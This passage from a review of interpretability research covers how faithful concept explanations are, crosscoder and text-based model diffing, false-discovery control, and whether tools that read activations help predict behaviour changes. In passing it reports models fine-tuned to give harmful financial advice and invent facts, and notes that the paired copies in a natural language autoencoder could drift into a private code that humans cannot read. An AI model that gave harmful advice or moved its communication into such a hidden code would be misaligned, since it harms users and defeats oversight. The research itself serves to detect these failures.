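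The other measures rely on a surrogate, a function that computes the model's output from the explanation. The small network in the completeness score is part of one. Kumar and Ahuja think of a surrogate as the calculation readers would have to do in their heads to get from the explanation to the output. A reader sees a few concepts with pictures and importance scores. If computing the output from these takes a network with a million trained parameters, the reader cannot get from the explanation to the output, even if the measured faithfulness is high. The surrogates in ICE and the completeness score also ignore the importance scores, so a method could display arbitrary scores without lowering its measured faithfulness.

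Their replacement, called SURF, has nothing to train. For each class, it multiplies the amount of each concept by that concept's importance and adds up the results:

score for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k)

SURF then measures two errors over all classes, not just the predicted one. The first is the average absolute difference between these scores and the model's. The second converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If the model gives crocodile 80% and zebra 20%, and the explanation gives 60% and 40%, this second error is 0.2.

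Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on three explanations whose relative quality they knew. The first was perfect, using the final layer's own weights with one concept per class. The second replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and the third randomized the concepts as well. The percentages below are the share of images on which the surrogate and the model chose the same class.

| Explanation | Completeness surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF | SURF probability error |
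|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importance scores | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

The completeness surrogate did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones, which is alarming in a measure of faithfulness. But this result depends on how the surrogate is trained. With a different training objective, it matched the model's output about 6% of the time in all three cases. The experiment also used one concept per class, while the measure was designed for a shared set of many concepts. The completeness score is defined as the best possible recovery, which a badly trained network won't find. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of estimating completeness than against the definition.

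SURF's success was partly built in, since the perfect explanation consists of the same weights that SURF's formula multiplies and adds. In the more informative middle row, the surrogate chose the model's class 97.5% of the time even with random importance scores, but its probabilities were almost entirely wrong. Agreement on the class is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

### How existing methods rank

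Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class, using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. They learned each class's concepts from all the images that the model assigned to it, correctly or not, which suits a study of mistakes. In the table, ConceptSHAP is the method of Yeh and colleagues. CRAFT applies matrix factorisation repeatedly to split concepts into smaller ones, and CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis.

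| Method | Probability error | Class-score error | Same class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best, the sparse autoencoder, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The ranking of the methods also changes with the task. On a model that predicts about 40 facial attributes, MCD had a smaller error than the sparse autoencoder. On a model that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the model's estimates by 3.67 years on average. The model is wrong by 5.14 years on average, so explanations this inaccurate would be of limited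 use for diagnosing its errors.

Most methods look much better in the last column, and those figures do limit how many of the model's mistakes a method can fail to reproduce. The Caltech model gets about 4.4% of its test images wrong. If that rate holds for the benchmark images, HU-MCD, which disagrees with the model on only 0.3% of them, must reproduce at least nine in ten of the wrong labels. But explaining why the model chose crocodile over zebra requires getting the scores of both classes right for the same photograph, and a method can reproduce the label "crocodile" without doing that.

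Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most methods go wrong here. These methods learn the crocodile concepts only from images that the model classifies as crocodiles, and those concepts describe other images poorly.

Some of the poor results may come from reading the importance scores in a way their designers didn't intend. ConceptSHAP's scores are shares of the completeness score, not weights to multiply and add. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that readers have no other way to combine what the explanation shows them. SURF is also limited to the final layer, where the model's own calculation is a weighted sum. Most of the computation that turns pixels into a crocodile score happens in earlier layers, and Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to those layers for future work.

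### Dependence on the labelled dataset

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined methods that take their concepts from a labelled collection of images. It explained the same scene classifier with two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the top concepts for an ice hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road.

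A method that labels individual neurons gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons when it used ADE20k instead of Pascal. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Concept activation vectors also differed between the two datasets. Across 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet both versions detected their concepts reasonably well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the mix of images in each dataset. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and "dog" appeared in the Pascal explanation of a cornfield.

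They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale that adjusts for how rare each label is, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a second dataset, of birds, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. All five of the top concepts for "bathroom", including toilet, shower and bathtub, were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network detects bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by detecting the toilet.

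The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for another purpose. A low score could therefore mean that this network doesn't represent toilets well, and a faint toilet signal could still contribute to a decision. The finding casts doubt on the bathroom explanation but doesn't refute it.

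Methods that discover concepts in the model's own activations don't need a labelled collection, and any concept they find is one the layer represents in some form. ACE and ConceptSHAP, both from 2019, work this way. Kumar and Ahuja later cited the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as a reason to discover concepts instead of relying on a fixed list. The choice of images still matters, because an algorithm can only discover concepts that appear in them. HU-MCD uses 400 images per class from the model's training set, which fits Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to use images similar to the training data. Discovered concepts also come without names, and people found a third of HU-MCD's concepts unrecognisable.

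### Complete enough and short enough

Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied how many concepts people can use. They recruited 125 people, who generally knew little about machine learning, and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which concepts were present and guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. The fourth group guessed the model's choice from example images for each class, without concepts.

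| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more time and missed more when the lists of concepts were longer, and they did not predict the model's answers any better. Even the short list was barely better than example images, although the test used only photographs where applying the concept explanation correctly gave the model's answer.

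When Ramaswamy and colleagues showed people that longer explanations matched the model more often and asked which length they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The paper's upper limit of 32 therefore reflects people's preferences, since nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. The researchers note that engineers debugging a model might accept longer lists for greater accuracy. Even so, 32 is far fewer than the hundreds of concepts that methods of the time used, and fewer than the 53 that Yeh and colleagues found for a classifier of 50 animals.

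More concepts don't always make an explanation more faithful. When Kumar and Ahuja added concepts, ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which this levelling off happens. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many.

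A method can also keep a large set of concepts and display only the few that matter most for one class or image. The completeness score for the full set then doesn't apply to the displayed concepts. If 53 concepts together score 0.9, the five displayed may score much less, and the method would have to calculate their score separately.

Cutting concepts to maximise completeness can also remove the ones that explain a model's failures. Suppose that "water" causes a model to give the wrong answer on 20 of 1,000 test images and the right one on 5, and that a concept-only version with 82% accuracy reproduces all 25 answers. If removing "water" reverses those answers, accuracy rises to 83.5% and the completeness score rises from 0.90 to 0.92. An analyst maximising completeness would therefore drop "water", even though it explains the 20 mistakes. An analyst who chose concepts for their agreement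 with the model on misclassified images would keep it, though the resulting list might describe the model's ordinary behaviour less well.

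## What can be learned from differences between two language models?

A language model's mistakes are harder to count than an image classifier's, because free text can't be checked against a single right label. After a developer trains the model further, fixed tests find only the kinds of new mistake that their designers thought of. Researchers therefore use model diffing, an automatic search for systematic differences between two models. Some methods compare the models' activations, and others compare only the text they write.

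### A dictionary shared by two models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of concepts for one model. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one for two models together. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder turns their activation vectors, a and b, into a single list of coefficients f₁, f₂ and so on. Each concept j, usually called a feature in this work, has a direction vⱼ in the first model and a direction wⱼ in the second. In the original version, training minimises

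‖a − Σ fⱼvⱼ‖² + ‖b − Σ fⱼwⱼ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖vⱼ‖ + ‖wⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure the error in reconstructing each model's activations from the coefficients. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most coefficients at zero. Because the models share the coefficients, an analyst can compare the lengths of a feature's two directions. If vⱼ has shrunk to zero, the feature contributes nothing to reconstructing the first model's activations and looks exclusive to the second model.

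Some chat-only features come from the way the crosscoder learns, so a developer who has turned a base model into a chat model can't assume that the training added all of them.

### How a shared feature can look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces features that falsely appear to exist only in the chat model to the L1 penalty, which can produce them in two ways. A hypothetical feature for apologies illustrates both.

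Suppose the chat model represents an apology with strength 1 and the base model represents it with strength 0.2. The feature's coefficient is 1 whenever the text contains an apology, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. Giving the base direction its proper length of 0.2 rebuilds the activations exactly but adds 0.1 to the penalty, while shrinking it to zero leaves a squared error of only 0.04. Training therefore shrinks the direction to zero, which the paper calls complete shrinkage, and only the chat model appears to represent the apology.

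Now suppose both models represent the apology with strength 1. A single shared feature has a direction of length 1 in each model, for a total of 2 in the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts also total 2, and they rebuild the activations equally well. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the analyst may see two exclusive features for one concept that the models share. The paper calls this latent decoupling and reports pairs of chat-only and base-only features that point in exactly the same direction.

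To check for these faults, the researchers measured how much each chat-only feature would help rebuild the base model's activations, relative to how much it helps rebuild the chat model's. A feature truly exclusive to the chat model should have a ratio near zero. With the L1 penalty, some ratios reached about 0.5 for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, mostly avoided the problem. It limits how many features can be active and doesn't penalise the length of their directions, so training doesn't reward shrinking a direction, and splitting a concept uses up two of the limited places. When the researchers compared the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder listed as chat-only with the 3,176 most chat-leaning features from BatchTopK, more of the BatchTopK features passed the check at every threshold. The L1 crosscoder had looked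 more productive at first because it listed many more chat-only features than BatchTopK did.

A feature can also look new because its direction has rotated. Suppose the base model represents apology along (1, 0) and fine-tuning rotates this direction to (0.6, 0.8). Five units of apology now give the activations (3, 4). A dictionary learned from the base model alone decomposes this into three units of apology and a remainder of (0, 4), which an analyst could mistake for a new concept. A crosscoder can give one feature a different direction in each model, but it may still learn two separate features for apology.

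*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that false positives of this kind may persist even with BatchTopK. It argues that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a concept that fine-tuning introduced from one that the model represents differently afterwards. The review therefore treats supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses that need further validation. In its example, a feature for "confessing previous faults" is found only in the fine-tuned model. This doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original lacks any representation that could produce confessions.

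Standard crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features exclusive to one model, because they tend to learn shared ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. It compared a Qwen model with a Llama model and found a Qwen-only feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism. The features' control over outputs is useful evidence of what they do, but their exclusivity is less certain, because a reserved feature has no direction in the other model by design.

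*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested its method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. The method found at least one feature that passed a causal test in all ten, while two BatchTopK versions did so in four. The paper reports this as a false-positive rate of 0% against 60%, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no such feature in a model, which most readers would call a miss. A method that listed 100 features for every model, 99 of them spurious, would also score 0%. The paper separately reports that its usual sign of a difference did not appear in stress tests where there was no real difference, which is better evidence on false discoveries.

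### Comparing what the models write

Many companies let outsiders use a model without giving them access to its activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' responses. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the first method, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of responses and lists how they differ. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences from all the prompts, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The hypothesis attributes the trait to the model that showed it in most of the group's differences. If that share is below 65%, the method discards the group.

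The second method passes both sets of responses through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE attached to one of its layers. For each SAE feature, it counts how many responses from A and from B activate the feature, then selects the features with the largest differences. Gemini relabels these features from examples and turns them into hypotheses. The features describe how Llama represents the text, so they may not correspond to anything in the two models being compared.

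To test a hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues used responses to 500 further prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw each pair in random order and chose which response fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. It didn't know which model the hypothesis named. Let J be 1 if the judge chose the named model, −1 if it chose the other model and 0 if it chose neither. Over n prompts,

frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

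accuracy = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy in one score, the share of prompts with J = 1 minus the share with J = −1, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues show that this is a problem because very different behaviours can get the same score. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

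### Harmful advice, a hidden assumption and more tables

The researchers made three comparisons. The difference was known beforehand in two of them, which involved a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third compared the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned models and the Gemini preview.

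| Model | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident or simplified solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen | Often makes up facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |
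| Gemma | Gives shorter, less detailed answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to make tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |

The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to 17 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model every time. The older combined score would give this hypothesis 0.03 and the one about shorter answers 0.73, although the harmful advice matters far more. The harmful-advice hypothesis rarely applied partly because few WildChat users ask for financial advice.

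The hypothesis about made-up facts concerns mistakes most directly, but the evidence for it is weaker. The judge found a difference on about 195 prompts, and on about 56 of those it rated the original model as making up more. It was also instructed to use only the texts it was given and no outside knowledge, so it is a poor check on facts.

Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption about gender. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model does show the assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But Kempf and colleagues found only 57 prompts among the 1,000 that were suited to revealing it. They generated 200 responses to each from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The responses therefore contained little for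 the methods to find, and summarising them better would not have helped.

The judge was also inconsistent about gender. It classified one packing guide for Morocco as assuming a female user and another as neutral, although both advised modest dress "especially for women". The differences the two methods did find, such as the shorter answers, were real side effects of the fine-tuning. An analyst who didn't know about the planted assumption could easily have mistaken them for the main result.

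Nobody had planted or documented a difference between the two Gemini versions. Both methods reported more tables in the preview, and a direct count, which doesn't depend on a judge, confirmed this discovery. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The increase in tables is a change of style, though, and the count doesn't show whether the preview's answers are better or worse.

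### What the tie between the methods means for concepts

Across the three comparisons, the two methods produced hypotheses with similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness ratings. The language-model method described behaviour at a higher level, and the judge usually accepted more of its hypotheses on the original 1,000 prompts. The SAE method was better at locating specific tokens and formatting. Using a dictionary of concepts to describe how two sets of responses differ therefore had no overall advantage over having a language model read the responses.

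The tie is weaker evidence about concepts inside the models, because neither method examined the models' internals. Gemini also wrote the final hypotheses for both methods, which may have made the two sets more alike. The measures cover only the hypotheses a method produced, so two methods could tie on accuracy even if one missed many more real differences.

Concepts could still have an advantage when a difference between models rarely appears in their output. Kempf and colleagues think access to the Gemma model's activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender, but they did not test this. An activation method would also need text that activates the assumption, and WildChat may contain too little such text.

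### Controlling false discoveries

A search that produces many hypotheses will find some that look good by luck. If a hypothesis applies to only four held-out prompts, a judge that guesses will get all four right one time in 16. Among 40 such hypotheses, two or three would reach 100% accuracy by chance.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) address this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* by testing each hypothesis statistically. They first group prompts by topic. For each group, GPT-5 receives about 20 responses from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the two sets of responses differ. Another language model, the discriminator, then receives the hypothesis and one new response at a time, without being told which model wrote the response. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the first of the two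 models being compared.

If the hypothesis is useful, responses from the first model should get higher ratings. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random response from the first model gets a higher rating than a random response from the second. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. A Mann–Whitney test gives each hypothesis a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the ratings carried no information about which model wrote the response.

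The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects which hypotheses to keep. It ranks M hypotheses from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the i-th p-value with a limit of 0.05 × i / M. It keeps the last hypothesis whose p-value is below its limit, along with all those ranked before it. With 135 hypotheses, a single strong result would need a p-value below 0.0004, but if 108 have low p-values, the limit for the 108th is 0.04. The aim is that, on average, no more than 5% of the hypotheses kept are false.

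Pope and colleagues applied this to three ways of changing a model. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on another model's step-by-step reasoning. Knowledge editing changed ten facts directly in a model's weights. Unlearning was meant to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
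|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is reassuring because it shows that the method can return no findings even after GPT-5 has written 135 plausible hypotheses. Each unlearning hypothesis got 400 ratings, against 120 for distillation, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. On unfinished sentences, the unlearned model more often left blanks or gave vague or incorrect completions, but the effect was small, with an average AUC of 0.59.

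The counts also depend on the discriminator. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with the usual discriminator, but 14 did when the researchers repeated the analysis with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. The order of the three changes by size was the same with all three discriminators.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for patterns in a single model. For example, they looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They first tested five methods in which a language model decides what it has discovered, and tried to reproduce each discovery with 100 new queries. They estimated that between about 40% and 95% of the discoveries were false, depending on the method. Asking the model under study to describe its own behaviour did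 worst on the text tasks.

Their remedy uses e-values, which measure evidence against the hypothesis that there is no pattern. An e-value resembles the winnings from a fair bet of one dollar that there is a pattern. If there is none, the expected return is at most a dollar, so a large return is strong evidence. Multiplying the e-values from successive batches gives a running total, which lets an investigator spend more queries on promising hypotheses without invalidating the test. To limit false discoveries to a share α among K hypotheses, the investigator keeps the k with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

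k × (k-th largest e-value) ≥ K / α

With 20 hypotheses and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 200. A single hypothesis would need an e-value of 200 to pass, but five could pass together with e-values of 40 each.

Adding this test to the five methods reduced false discoveries to about the 10% target on average, although some methods exceeded it on particular tasks. It also lost 36% of the true discoveries for the same number of queries. Part of this loss arises because the investigator must fix K in advance. The paper's own method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In return, it limits the information from earlier results available to the search, and it stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough or it has used its share of queries. On the text tasks, DISCO made 7.1 discoveries per run that held up on new queries, compared with 4.4 for a similar method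 that fixes the number of hypotheses in advance.

Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in other ways. A low false discovery rate means most of the reported patterns are real for prompts like those tested, but the search may still have missed others.

### Why telling two models apart doesn't explain a failure

Pope and colleagues count a hypothesis as validated if GPT-5 finds it plausible and the discriminator can use it to work out which model wrote new responses. They describe validated hypotheses as "statistically supported, human-readable indicators of distributional differences" and say that not every clause has to be an accurate causal account. The hypotheses often combine tone, style and content because every extra clue helps the discriminator, and the test applies to each hypothesis as a whole.

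One of their own experiments shows that a hypothesis can predict how two models differ without identifying the cause. They instructed a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone interested in acquiring wealth, and compared it with the same model without the instruction, repeating this for 36 personas. Nearly every hypothesis passed validation, but about a third didn't name the persona, according to a language-model judge that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Those hypotheses still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the ones that named it. Most described related but vaguer traits. A reader who saw only one of them would have learned about a validated difference but been misled about its cause.

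The gap is wider for failures, because a difference can identify a model but be unrelated to its mistakes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A to produce model B and collects 500 answers from each. B makes 15 more errors than A, all because it now interprets 3/4 as 4 March when the user meant 3 April. B's answers are also shorter than A's.

| Difference | A's answers | B's answers | AUC | B's extra errors it explains |
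|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 0.90 | 0 of 15 |
| Misreads the date | 0 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 0.515 | 15 of 15 |

Brevity would pass the test easily but explain none of the errors. The date problem explains all of them, but it would appear only about twice in a test with 60 answers from each model, the number used for reasoning distillation, and that is too few to pass. GPT-5 probably would not have proposed it either, because more than half of all 20-answer samples from B would contain no misread date. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare failures.

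A validated difference can still suggest where to look for a cause. After the ten facts were edited, the Llama model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A conventional test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. One edit had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question about where a man lived when he died, and Pope and colleagues suspect that this edit affected other topics. To test this, they could repeat the ten edits with a city in another country and count how many entertainers the model still links to Albania.

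## Does reading concepts inside a model help predict what would change its behaviour?

To test a suspected cause, such as the Tirana edit, someone has to think of the right experiment and run it. If engineers could use concepts read from a model's activations to predict which change would affect its behaviour, they could run fewer experiments and put more trust in explanations where no experiment is possible.

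*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether access to a language model's activations helps a predictor tell which prompt edits will change the model's behaviour. The test cases come from a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which searches for odd behaviour and measures which edits change it. The researchers judge an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

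### From an odd answer to a tested cause

In the paper's main example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made a mistake when explaining an animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, giving a range of 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

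CHIVE found this by sampling. Karvonen and colleagues ran each target model on the same 4,714 prompts, mostly WildChat conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 screened the responses, rated from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour was, and kept prompts that scored at least 3 and showed the behaviour in at least 30% of responses. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for each behaviour, in this case whether the response treats max as the top of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered this question for every later response, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable.

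An agent running on Opus then investigated each behaviour with about 10 to 15 experiments. In each experiment it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured the rate again. These are some of its results for randomNum.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Renamed multiplier and offset | 10% |
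| Renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters a and b reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. Changing only one of the names also removed most of the errors, so the mistake seems to require both names. Finally, a judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. For the evaluation data, the pipeline collected five scores per investigation and kept those that averaged at least 8.

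The pair of names is therefore a tested cause of this error for this model and prompt. The experiments do not show how Gemma computes the wrong range or why training produced this tendency. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not about internal computation or training data.

The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. The agent rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because 43% of responses were still wrong when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so a reluctance to mention them may well contribute. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and base their evaluation only on the measured outcomes.

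### The rule for true and false claims

Each investigation produces up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The researchers discard edits with shifts in between.

The gap protects the labels from sampling noise. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, two batches of 30 responses will typically differ by around 13 points even when the edit does nothing, so such an edit would almost never appear to cause a 50-point shift. The false claims are also reasonably hard to spot, because each describes an edit that the investigating agent selected as worth testing.

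For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept those with a concrete mechanism, balanced the true and false ones, and removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effect they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims, 682 true and 612 false. The same procedure left 1,497 claims for a second target, Qwen3-8B.

### Three ways of reading activations

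The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript and one claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it received nothing else. In the other conditions it could call one tool up to five times to read the target model's activations.

The first tool, a sparse autoencoder, returned the 15 most active features and their labels for each word or word fragment the predictor selected.

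The second was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations it receives as input. The predictor chose a stretch of the transcript and asked the oracle, for example, what the model was representing there.

The third was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It replaces the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h in the place where a word would normally enter, and writes a short description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained,

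FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. Always returning h̄ would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could meet this objective by developing a private code instead of using readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text. For example, an NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words.

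### No improvement over the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the predictions separated true claims from false ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. They repeated the Gemma test with two other predictors.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
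| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the nine combinations beat its baseline, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. With Opus, the researchers also varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions per call. The differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The NLA's difference at the main settings is −0.012 in this comparison, while the table above implies −0.006, but neither figure suggests a benefit. These tools could still give a very small improvement on these claims, but a useful one looks unlikely.

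The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and for all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims. Predictions also did not improve when the predictor was given every NLA description of a short transcript at once, or when Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they presumably knew how to use the tools and had no obvious wish to see them fail.

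### Why the descriptions didn't help

An edit's effect depends on a relation between something in the prompt and something in the response. The tools nearly always described both, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. To see how often the descriptions stated the relation itself, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the NLA descriptions for 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. A description explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only 3 claims (0.6%). Checking every position in the transcripts, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%. They did not run this check on the other two tools.

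Vaguer clues were common. At least one description supported the causal relation for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Predicting which claims were true from the frequency of such clues alone gave an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the clues to that predictor's answers raised its AUC by 0.001.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA reversed the predictor's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these reversals were to "the edit has no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The predictor lost about 68 right answers and gained about 43.

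One apparent success shows how hard this pattern is to interpret. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions never mentioned that only some models generate text, so the predictor lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit did in fact change nothing. But a tool that pushes most answers towards "no effect" will be right about many false claims of an effect, whatever its descriptions contain.

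In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for their channels, without naming one. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave this edit a 0.56 probability of changing the behaviour. The NLA descriptions referred to famous streamers. This was on topic, since xQc is one, but it suggested the wrong cause, and the predictor lowered its probability to 0.32.

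### Training a predictor

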